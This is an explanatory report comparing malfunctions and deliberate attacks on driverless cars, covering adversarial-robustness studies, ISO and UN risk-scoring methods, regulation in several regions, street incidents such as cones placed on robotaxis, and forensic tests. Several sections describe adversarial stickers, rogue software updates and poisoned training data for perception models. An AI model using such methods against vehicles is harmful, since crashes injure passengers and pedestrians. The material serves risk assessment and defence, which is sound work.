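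Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues tested several on two standard image collections, most images were about as close to an error as the formula predicts. Training on noisy images also made the networks somewhat harder to attack, and adversarial training reduced errors on noisy and blurred images. This is good evidence that errors from noise and errors from attacks are connected, at least for small changes to stored images.

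The same formula also shows that a lower malfunction rate may help little against an attacker. If engineers cut the error rate in noise from 1% to one in 100 million, the distance to the nearest error grows from 0.23 to 0.56. Errors become a million times rarer, but the attacker needs a change only 2.4 times as large. Ford and colleagues conclude that models will not withstand worst-case changes until they are perfectly robust to average ones. Their work therefore supports treating ordinary errors as a warning of weakness to attack, but not treating an attack as a rare malfunction.

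They also found that improving one kind of robustness can harm another. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. It also did worse in fog, which a car meets far more often than it meets an attacker. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that earlier researchers described a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with data unlike the training data, but in the paper's own results, adversarial changes improved the ability to cope with such data under some conditions.

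Other evidence points to separate causes for adversarial weakness and ordinary malfunction. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial weakness to networks squeezing many features into too few dimensions, so that the features overlap. The researchers tested whether the weakness was simply a sign of a less capable network. As they squeezed the networks harder, accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in step with accuracy on clean images, while resistance to attack was low throughout.

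The test shows that a network can handle most corrupted images correctly and still be easy to attack. The researchers also read the result as evidence that the two weaknesses have different causes, but the test is less decisive on that point, because resistance that is already low cannot fall much further.

Perhaps the most encouraging result for driving comes from *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025), which tested vision-language models (trained on images and text together) against attacks on driving perception. Without any adversarial training, these models resisted the attacks much better than conventional networks. This fits the view that broader training helps with both malfunctions and deliberate interference. But the attacks were "unseen" only in that they had not been used in training, and resisting them is easier than resisting an attacker who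 studies the model and adapts.

Even if the two weaknesses share a cause, it can only be in the car's learned components. A better classifier can't restore LiDAR echoes that an attacker has removed or correct a false satellite position.

The consequences of an error don't depend on its cause, so a car that fails to detect a pedestrian will behave the same way whether fog or a laser was responsible. *RESBev* therefore treats attacks and natural corruptions as a single class of "perception anomalies". Nascimento and colleagues ignored the causes altogether. In simulations of a junction without traffic lights, they fed six kinds of false perception directly into the part of the car that plans and controls its movement, and compared 9,661 such runs with 8,695 normal ones.

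Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, delays and errors in angle all significantly raised the odds of a collision. A steady drift in an object's position brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds. Engineers can use results like these to estimate what follows an error, whether a malfunction or an attack caused it, but not how often the error will happen. For that, they need driving data for malfunctions and a threat model for attacks.

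## How do engineers and regulators analyse the two causes?

Engineers analyse malfunctions and deliberate attacks under different standards, most of which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. The standards are voluntary, although approval authorities often accept them as evidence of careful work.

One hazard, "the car does not stop at a stop sign", shows what each method covers. A company would have to defend its ratings with its own data, and another team could reasonably rate some differently.

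### When a part or program fails

ISO 26262 (2018), the functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), engineers pair a malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Severity (S0 to S3) ranges from no injuries to injuries that may be fatal. Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in that situation. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how easily the driver or other people could prevent the harm.

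Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign at 50 km/h while someone is crossing. The crash could kill, so the severity is S3. If the car comes to 500 stop signs a day and someone is crossing at one in 100, it encounters someone crossing five times a day. The exposure is therefore E4, the rating for situations that occur on almost every trip. Controllability is C3 when fewer than 90% of people could avoid the harm, which seems right when there is no driver and the person crossing expects the car to stop.

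The standard combines the ratings in a table that gives the same result as adding the three numbers:

S + E + C = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10

A sum of 10 means ASIL D, the strictest of four automotive safety integrity levels. A sum of 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the sum is below 7 or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

| Situation, with someone crossing | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
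|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car, ordinary weather | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| Level 2 car with a supervising driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| Driverless car, dense fog | S3 | E2 | C3 | B |

Exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often the fault occurs. The integrity level then determines how rare engineers must make the fault. For ASIL D, the usual hardware target is fewer than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would accumulate that many hours in about seven years.

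Software has no comparable failure rate, so ISO 26262 recommends or highly recommends particular development and testing methods for each level. These methods fit AI components badly. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the car-parts supplier ZF, Germany's information security office and a testing company, notes that existing standards apply to conventional programs. A reviewer can check the line of code that makes a car wait at a junction, but a trained classifier has no such line for recognising the junction sign.

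Fog lowers the rating by two levels because the car is rarely in fog. This makes sense for a random fault but not for an attack, because an attacker can wait for a foggy morning.

### When nothing is broken

In glare, a classifier may miss a sign even though it runs correctly and the camera works as designed. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers such functional insufficiencies. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops watching the road because a Level 2 system seems to manage alone.

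Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For the stop sign, these could include a low sun behind the sign, snow on its face, or a lorry parked in front of it. They then estimate how often each condition leads to harm and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they improve the function or restrict where and when the car may drive.

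Suppose that 1% of stop-sign passes happen in low sun and that the classifier misses one sign in 1,000 in that light. Each day, a fleet of 4,000 cars making 500 passes each would make 20,000 passes in low sun and miss 20 signs. If someone were crossing at one in 100 of the missed signs, the fleet would have a dangerous encounter every five days on average.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in low sun is below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 low-sun passes without a miss. A test fleet of 20 cars with the same driving pattern would collect them in 30 days. The test is fairly cheap because the engineers already know which condition to test.

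Conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to analyse. ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers redesign the system to reduce the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones by driving long distances, running random simulations and studying incidents. Driving into thick smoke probably became a known scenario after the Zoox robotaxi did it.

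ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats. It covers a festival poster on a stop sign that accidentally confuses the classifier, but a poster designed to confuse the classifier falls under the cybersecurity standard.

### When someone wants the car to fail

ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) describes a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). Engineers identify what an attacker could damage, describe the resulting harm, and rate its impact from negligible to severe. They then list the steps that lead to the harm, called the attack path, and rate how feasible the attack is.

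The safety impact rating comes from the HARA scale, so S3 becomes "severe". The three attacks below can all cause the same crash, so they have the same impact.

- Covering the sign: someone puts a bag over it, the camera has no sign to detect, and the car drives on.
- Crafted sticker: someone studies one make of car, designs and tests a pattern, and puts it on the sign, which the classifier then misreads.
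- Rogue update: someone gets into the manufacturer's servers, passes off altered software as genuine, and the cars install a classifier that ignores stop signs.

The standard offers several ways to rate feasibility. The most detailed adds points for five things an attacker needs, so a higher total means a harder attack.

| Factor | Points in the published scale |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
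| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, custom-made 7, several custom-made types 9 |

A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. An example matrix in the standard combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. A severe impact has a value of 5 if feasibility is high, 4 if medium, 3 if low and 2 if very low.

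| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the sign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 5 |
| Crafted sticker | 17 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 31 | Very low | 2 |
| Rogue update | 19 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 48 | Very low | 2 |

The bag has the highest risk value. The two attacks on AI components or their software, the designed sticker and the update, share a much lower one. The sticker requires months of work, an expert and some knowledge of the product. The update also requires closely guarded information and access that is hard to get.

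But the sticker's score applies only to the person who designs it. Once that person publishes a working pattern, someone else can copy it in a few days. The copy might score 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 1 for opportunity, a total of 5, which raises the risk value from 2 to 5. The strip of tape that made a Tesla read 35 as 85 would also score low for anyone who had read about it. Engineers therefore have to repeat a TARA when new research appears.

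The score for the update changes similarly if the attacker is an insider. An employee with permission to release software might need a week (1), expertise (6), strictly confidential knowledge (11) and an easy opportunity (1). The total of 19 means medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. One more point would lower the risk value to 3.

Another method in the same standard considers only how the attacker reaches the target. An attack over a network has high feasibility, while one that needs physical contact has very low feasibility. Under this method, the rogue update has a risk value of 5, and the covered sign has a value of 2 if engineers count it as a physical attack. This reverses the earlier ranking. The method suits early designs, when engineers know little about the system, and it was made for attacks on electronics, not for attacks such as covering a sign.

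Even the detailed scale doesn't consider whether anyone has a motive for an attack or how often a prepared attack works. The success rate matters because most of the sign attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars failed. The safety rating also stays at "severe" whether an attack affects one car or 4,000, so the analysis leaves out the fleet-wide danger of the update unless the company adds its own measure of scale.

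A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) leaves out glare because there is no attacker to score, so a company that looked only at feasibility would overlook a sign its cars miss every evening at sunset. It's also debatable whether covering a sign with a bag belongs in a TARA, since the standard deals with the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electronics and the bag never touches them. Engineers may decide that the road authority is responsible for covered signs, in which case the company's analysis would omit the highest-scoring attack discussed here.

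### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for AI

When Alagarswamy and colleagues wrote their paper, a standard for AI safety in vehicles was still a draft. ISO published it in December 2024 as ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification, which it can issue faster than a full standard. The specification extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to errors in the outputs of AI components and to the data that developers use to train and test them.

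For the stop sign, engineers would first turn the vehicle's safety goal into a requirement for the classifier. A gentle stop from 50 km/h takes 48 metres, and a car covers another 14 metres during one second of processing. The classifier might therefore have to report the sign by the time the car is 62 metres away, in a specified share of cases. The engineers would then decide what data they need, including enough signs in low sun, at night and under snow. After testing, they would explain why the evidence supports a claim of safety, and after release they would keep checking whether the claim still holds.

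This partly solves the problem of having no line of code to review, because engineers can review the requirement and the data instead. But more images of snow-covered signs don't show how the classifier will respond to a pattern designed by someone who has studied the classifier, so engineers still need a threat model for that.

Alagarswamy and colleagues tried to address the two causes together. They proposed 50 requirements for AI in vehicles and tried out three of them in an audit of a sign recognition system. One of these requires the system's error to stay within an allowed worst case, whether the error comes from weather, lighting or an adversarial attack. They rated this requirement highly recommended at all four integrity levels.

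The requirement works for both causes only if engineers define "worst case" separately for each. They can collect images of the thickest fog in which the car is allowed to drive, but for attacks they have to assume limits, such as the largest sticker that would escape notice, and the result depends on those limits.

### Putting both causes in one analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from control instead of faults or attackers. Engineers draw the controllers in a system, the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. They then ask how each command could be unsafe. For the planner's braking command, the four standard ways are:

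| Problem with the command | Result at the junction |
|---|---|
| The planner doesn't give it | The car drives through |
| The planner gives it when it shouldn't | The car stops in traffic for a picture of a sign |
| The planner gives it too late | The car starts to brake 15 metres from the line |
| The planner ends it too soon | The car pulls away before crossing traffic has passed |

Next, engineers look for reasons why the planner might act this way. If it doesn't brake because its data contain no stop sign, they list snow, a bag, a sticker, an outdated map and a rogue update together as possible causes. William Young and Leveson adapted the method for security as STPA-Sec, which also considers people who create these conditions on purpose.

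STPA can also include controllers outside the car, such as a road authority that replaces damaged signs or remote staff who tell a car to proceed. This would have been useful for the San Francisco power cut, when no component had failed but the remote staff were overloaded. But STPA produces no probabilities or risk values, so engineers need another way to decide which causes to deal with first.

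Engineers can also test for both causes together. *Cybersecurity Testing and Attack Propagation Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software* (Roberts, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Tallinn, includes a combined method for testing the safety and cybersecurity of driving algorithms.

STRIDE is a checklist for attacks from Microsoft that stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying an action later), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers ask whether any of the six could happen in each part of a system. A crafted sticker counts as tampering, while a rogue update might involve spoofing the manufacturer, tampering with the software and gaining privileges.

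*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) uses STRIDE to sort 42 threats to a self-driving car. It then rates each threat with DREAD, which averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Adversarial images scored 3.8, malicious code in a remote update 3.4 and tampering with the environment 2.8.

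The researchers assigned these scores using their own judgement, and some are hard to defend. They rated adversarial images as affecting more users (4) than a remote update (3), although an update can reach every car at once. They also counted snow, rain and fog as tampering, and recommended heated sensors against snow. These causes are mostly natural, but a checklist of attacks has no other category for them.

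Traffic sign recognition has a risk guide of its own, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosts on its website. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, applied NIST's general framework for AI risk to cars at Level 3 and above. They put natural and deliberate causes in one list and score each as:

risk = impact (1 to 3) + likelihood (1 to 4)

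A sign hidden by a tree is likely (3) and has a major impact (3), so it scores 6, or "critical". A sign that someone has damaged or tampered with is unlikely (1) but also has a major impact (3), so it scores 4, or "moderate". Poisoned training data and malware also score 4. The table compares these scores with the others, matching the threats as closely as their descriptions allow.

| Cause | TARA, detailed scale (1–5) | Wong Paz and colleagues (highest score given: 3.8) | Carlton and Eshete (2–7) |
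|---|---|---|---|
| Someone covers or tampers with the sign | 5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Someone uses a crafted sticker | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| Someone sends a rogue update | 2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| A tree hides the sign | No score | No score | 6 |

Only Carlton and Eshete's list allows a direct comparison between a tree and an attacker. But this requires giving tampering an average likelihood, which is little guide to the risk at the one junction an attacker chooses. The list also includes vandalism twice, once as a weakness of the model that companies should watch and once as an attack that they should reduce.

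Their practical recommendations are more useful than the scores. They advise companies to include altered signs in tests and compare the car's accuracy and speed of recognition with a human's. They also recommend penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers work out how each part could fail and what would follow. They suggest that companies tell the public about risks they haven't yet fixed. A company that followed these recommendations would test for both causes, even if it never decided how to rank them.

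### United Nations rules

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to analyse attacks in the countries that apply it. The version in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is in force and includes changes up to January 2025. To get approval for a type of vehicle, a manufacturer must have a certified cybersecurity management system and carry out a risk assessment for that type. It must also monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't require ISO/SAE 21434, but manufacturers commonly follow that standard to comply.

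An annex to UN Regulation 155 lists threats that manufacturers have to consider, including misuse of the update process, so the rogue update clearly falls under the regulation. The closest listed example to a sticker on a sign may be using a magnet to deceive a sensor in the gearbox. A later amendment improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to *UN R155* (2023) from GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Alagarswamy and colleagues concluded in 2023 that Regulation 155 did not consider problems specific to AI.

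The UN's new rules on automated driving mainly address safety, whatever the cause. In June 2026, a UN forum approved identical versions under two agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 agreement, which has 62 parties, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in the others. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement but took part in the vote on the other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries put into effect through their own laws.

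The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in November 2026. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted six months after 30 July unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. If adopted, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The regulations require manufacturers to present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring after release and a device that records safety data. The regulations set no single pass mark, but the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

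A safety case can cover both glare and stickers on signs, but the detailed requirements still separate malfunction from deliberate interference. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have companies report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. A sticker on a sign doesn't threaten a control unit, so a company might report a crash it causes only as a safety event.

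The UN working group on automated vehicles adopted non-binding guidance on the rules in September. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a regularly updated guide, reports that seven governments, including China, the EU and the United States, asked in November for permission to start amending the rules. Their plan has at least two rounds, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

### The European Union

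Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the two causes in AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, for example through backups. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Act lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples, so it is more specific about AI than Regulation 155.

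However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. For vehicles covered by the EU's approval laws, the Act replaces most of its high-risk duties with a weaker one. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. Until it does so for a particular vehicle function, a carmaker doesn't violate Article 15 by selling a classifier that a sticker can fool.

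Under the EU's separate approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission requires a safety management system and documents showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks over its lifetime. Regulation 155 covers attacks on the same vehicles. A European manufacturer therefore has to address both malfunction and deliberate interference, but mostly under vehicle law rather than the AI Act.

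### The United States

The United States has no approval step in which an authority examines a car's hazard or threat analysis. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards, relying mainly on crash reports and recalls.

Under an order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and amended in 2025, companies must report certain crashes if an automated system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Reports of the most serious crashes are due within five days. If a car runs an altered stop sign at an empty junction and doesn't crash, the company doesn't have to report it. Missing a malfunction in this way loses some information, but similar errors will eventually cause a crash somewhere, whereas unreported incidents may be the only early warning of an attack.

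A recall depends more on whether a vehicle has a safety defect than on what causes the danger. A company must notify NHTSA within five working days of deciding that such a defect exists. A weakness that an attacker could use can count as a defect, as in the 2015 Jeep recall, and NHTSA's 2016 guidance treats a software vulnerability as a possible defect even before anyone has exploited it. A classifier that misses signs covered by tape could in principle qualify too. It's less clear whether a sticker that took an expert six months to design would reveal a defect or only the limits of current technology.

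NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance for carmakers is voluntary, but a 2025 Commerce Department rule bars certain connected-car and self-driving software with links to China or Russia from model year 2027. The rule addresses deliberate interference by those who could reach a whole fleet, a risk that a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) would not cover.

In October 2026 NHTSA presented a UN working group with possible chapters for a document on automated driving. The 15 topics listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) don't include cybersecurity, but they do include safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and emergency responders, all areas in which robotaxis have had trouble.

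### China

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. Like the UN rules, it requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026). Authorities will assess the manufacturer's abilities, review its safety case and run confirmatory tests. The Chinese standard adds more detailed technical requirements and a common set of test scenarios.

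The most relevant rule, which 凤凰网 reported from the June draft, requires cars to cope on their own when communications or remote assistance fail. According to TechNode, the final text also covers remote assistance, so this requirement has probably survived in some form.

A rule like this covers both causes, because a car without a signal needs the same response whether a mobile mast has lost power or someone is jamming it. It would also deal with the kind of failure that may have stopped Baidu's cars in Wuhan. But it doesn't help against false instructions sent from a stolen remote account. China also separates safety from security, with a separate mandatory standard for vehicle cybersecurity, GB 44495-2024.

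Some cities have added rules about stranded cars. Shanghai measures that took effect on 30 October require companies to send someone to an immobilised driverless test or demonstration vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Each remote safety officer may supervise one car, or up to three with permission. If 100 cars stopped at once, as in Wuhan, a company with one officer for every three cars would have 34 officers to handle them remotely and might need close to 100 people on the streets to meet the 15-minute limit.

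More specific rules for AI may follow. On 10 November a national committee published drafts of six guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including separate ones on information security, testing end-to-end driving systems, and risk assessment. Comments are open until 10 December, and the final documents will not be mandatory.

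## Has deliberate interference happened on real roads, and how would anyone know?

People have deliberately stopped, blocked and damaged robotaxis on public streets many times, using traffic cones, parked cars, eggs and the companies' own booking apps. These methods required no knowledge of how the cars' models work.

### Cones, eggs and fifty bookings

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis in San Francisco. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running up to a car, setting a cone on it and making sure that nobody was inside. The car's lights began to flash, and it stayed put until somebody removed the cone. The group did this dozens of times within a few months to protest against the use of the city as a testing ground. It also thought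 it was funny that a cone could defeat a car worth billions in research. According to Fortune (2024), the group used a video in July to encourage others to copy the method before a state vote on expanding the service, but the companies won the vote.

The people placing the cones wanted publicity, and all they needed was a cone and the knowledge that it makes the car stop. Ziwen Wan, whose study of over-cautious planners found similar weaknesses in open-source software, told KQED that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. He had not studied Waymo's or Cruise's software, and neither company explained why a cone stops its cars.

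Waymo called the protests "vandalism", according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*. But a cone does no damage, which caused a legal problem in Denver three years later. After Waymo started service there in September 2026, a man began stopping his Toyota in front of its cars, surrounding them with cones and throwing eggs at them. Stumpf reports around 30 incidents in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. The district attorney's office saw no crime because there was no damage. Waymo disagreed because it had to take the cars out of service and clean them, which cost roughly $2,000 in total, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. By late November prosecutors were collecting evidence of damage and looking for a legal way to make him stop.

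Another case needed no contact with a car. In July 2025, 50 people went to San Francisco's longest dead-end street at dusk and all ordered a Waymo at once. Riley Walz, the software engineer who organised it, announced it that October as the first "WAYMO DDOS", after the distributed denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests. According to his account in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee, or about $250 in total. Waymo later stopped rides within two blocks until the morning.

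Walz compared the result to the end of a big concert, which is fair because 50 real customers would have caused the same queue. KQED mentions an earlier incident in which dozens of robotaxis mistakenly gathered in a residential cul-de-sac and clogged it, apparently without deliberate interference.

Damage to a robotaxi doesn't always count as deliberate interference, since people who set fire to a car want to destroy it and don't care how it drives. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people burned five Waymo cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles*. A company representative told Fortune (2025) that at least six had been damaged. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025) reported that Waymo did not believe the protests were related to the company specifically.

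Vandalism and interference with driving can overlap, though. A human driver surrounded by a hostile crowd may try to edge away, while a car that won't move towards people will probably stay. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a case of vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger. Someone who relies on the car staying still to attack it or its passenger is also interfering with its driving.

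### Satellite jamming

Jamming and spoofing have affected road vehicles too, mostly as a side effect. In 2013 the US radio regulator proposed a fine of nearly $32,000 for a man who had used a jammer in his company truck to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer had also interfered with a satellite-based landing system at Newark airport. In 2024, during the war in Gaza, navigation apps showed drivers in Israel that they were in Beirut, because the military was disrupting satellite signals to defend against missiles and drones.

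Neither case involved self-driving vehicles, and human drivers can ignore a satnav that puts them in the wrong country. A robotaxi could also easily reject a position error of 100 kilometres. The slow, sideways error of less than a metre that Shen and colleagues calculated is harder to notice. But a truck driver with a jammer changes the threat model for localisation, because he would degrade the signal of every self-driving car he passed without knowing or caring. Engineers would have to plan for him even if nobody ever wanted to attack a robotaxi.

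### How realistic are the laboratory attacks?

None of the cases above involved an adversarial example. Researchers have fooled production cars with stickers and tape, but these were tests with a driver ready to brake. They have disputed whether such attacks matter outside tests for nearly as long as they have studied them. The 2022 survey *SoK* cites a 2017 paper that claimed there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in the object detectors of self-driving cars. Two papers in 2018 demonstrated working physical attacks on camera detectors, and the number of studies grew rapidly from 2019.

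*SoK* describes two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between what a person can do on a street, such as putting up a sticker, and the pixel values the model receives. The survey excluded studies that only altered stored images without justifying that this was feasible in driving. The second gap is between the model's error and what the car does. The survey found a general lack of tests on whole driving systems, even among the 53 papers it included.

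Ningfei Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the second gap in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They took well-known attacks that hide stop signs from a detector and checked whether a complete driving system would then run the sign. None of the attacks made it do so. Their designers had assumed a mix of sign sizes that didn't match what a camera sees on a real approach, and had ignored how the car brakes and how its other software works. When Wang's team designed an attack that took these things into account, the car ran the sign far more often. The gap was real, but part of it existed because the earlier attacks weren't designed for a complete driving system.

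Another sceptical argument is that attackers may lack the knowledge or access they need. In *Crash Course*, Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024) asked whether automated driving can still outperform human drivers when somebody attacks it. They reviewed 14 studies of attacks on a finished model and noted which of four things each attack required: the model's parameters, its outputs, direct control of its input, or an object placed on the road. They argue that a real attacker would seldom have the first three, because carmakers keep their models secret and changing the camera's data means breaking into the car first. Placing an object is more realistic, but the attacker has to know the victim's route, and weather or light can spoil the pattern.

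Marchiori and colleagues compared automated and human drivers at each SAE level on four criteria: ease of attack, response time, recovery time and adaptability. They concluded that attacks become easier as automation increases, especially crude attacks that only disrupt the system. They also expected highly automated cars to recover from an attack faster, because these cars already have to cope without a driver. They based the comparison on reasoning, without experiments or crash data, and propose testing the criteria on a practical test bed.

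The cones are evidence against their view of recovery. A human driver would get out and remove a cone from the bonnet in perhaps 20 seconds, but the driverless cars in San Francisco waited for somebody to come. The street cases do fit well with their view that disruption is the easier kind of attack.

They also call secrecy about models the best protection until better defences exist, though they admit that this is security by obscurity. The tests on commercial cars partly support them, since most of the transferred sign-hiding attacks failed. Secrecy protects less well against other methods. The pictures that Ma and colleagues made with an image generator fooled commercial systems too. Gupta and Passerone review an attack in which the attacker saw only the final output of a LiDAR model but still placed an object in the scene that misled seven different models.

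Those who take the threat more seriously point to the cost and scale of attacks. Louay Abdelkader, a product manager at QNX, which supplies software to carmakers, argues that AI has greatly shortened the time hackers need to find and exploit a weakness. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*, gives no measurements to support this, and QNX benefits when carmakers worry about security. The claim is plausible for flaws in servers and dashboard computers, where hackers mostly read and test code. It's less obviously true of roadside attacks, because somebody still has to print the pattern, put it up and try it on a car. Some roadside attacks are already cheap, though. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80.

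The growth in deployment is easier to verify. Waymo had expanded to 11 large US cities by August 2026, according to Hong, and by December its cars were covering another four million miles a week, according to Stumpf. More cars give an attacker more targets and more chances to watch how a particular model behaves, which partly makes up for not having its parameters.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Suppose that a pattern on a stop sign fools the detector on half of all passes, that the error lasts long enough to matter in a fifth of those, and that someone is crossing in a tenth of what remains:

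0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

The attack fails 99 times out of 100, but it still produces ten dangerous encounters a day if robotaxis pass the sign 1,000 times a day. The failure rate and the number of encounters both depend heavily on the middle factor, which most studies have not measured.

Researchers have also focused on different goals from those of people who interfere with cars on the street. *SoK* sorts attacks on the correctness of a model's output by their goal: causing a safety hazard, making the car break a traffic rule, or leaving it stuck. It found only a few papers on leaving cars stuck, but the cones, the Denver blockades and the mass booking were all meant to stop cars or keep them occupied. Such an attack doesn't have to cross either gap, because the car is responding as its designers intended. The safest forecast is probably that this kind of interference will continue, but that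 tells us little about anyone who wants to cause a crash, since they would have no reason to post a video.

### Could an investigator tell the causes apart?

Investigators have to establish what caused the car's error, whether someone caused it deliberately, and who. The first two are easy when the cause is a cone. In Denver, the cars' cameras filmed the man, police had his photograph, and they traced his Toyota to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* reports that a Waymo investigator attributed about 30 recorded incidents to the same suspect and the company sought charges in seven of them. Even so, police hadn't released a name, and people could only guess at his motive from who owned the car.

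Investigators can learn much less from the vehicle's outward behaviour. Fortune (2025) described some Waymo cars stopping abruptly with their hazard lights blinking during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. A car with a cone on its bonnet had looked much the same two years earlier. To tell the causes apart, investigators need evidence from inside the car or from the place where it failed, and each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation.

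| Evidence | What would suggest interference | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor logs | The camera shows a pedestrian, but LiDAR echoes from that direction are scrambled | Spray, exhaust fumes or another car's laser |
| Repetition at one place | Many cars fail at the same sign, starting on a particular day | A new billboard, a fallen branch or an error in the map |
| Physical traces | A sticker or patch on the sign or road | Graffiti, repairs or old lane markings |
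| Software signatures | The program in the car differs from the one that the company released | An update that failed halfway or a fault in memory |

A software signature is a code that a company uses a secret key to calculate from a program file. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the code no longer matches. A mismatch is probably the clearest evidence in the table, but only of tampering with stored software. A rogue update that an insider signed with the company's own key would pass the signature check, so investigators would have to compare the file with the version engineers reviewed. A model trained on poisoned data would pass both checks, because the company built, reviewed and signed it in good faith.

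If cars repeatedly miss a stop sign at the same junction, the cause is probably at the roadside, since random faults such as bit flips would be no more likely there than elsewhere. But repetition doesn't show whether someone tampered with the sign or a hedge is hiding it. Comparing different vehicles helps a little. If one make of car misses the sign while other makes stop, the cause may be a pattern designed to fool that make, or just a weakness that only that make has.

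For a sticker, the most informative test is to replay the car's recording. Investigators can run the saved images through the same version of the software, check that the error happens again, then edit the sticker out and see whether the correct label returns. If it does, the sticker caused the error. McAfee's team did a similar test on a real road sign by removing stickers one by one. To judge intent, investigators could add 1,000 random marks of the same size and colour to the same images. If only one causes an error, the sticker's effect is unlikely to be accidental. If 300 do, a vandal with no interest in cars could easily have made the mark.

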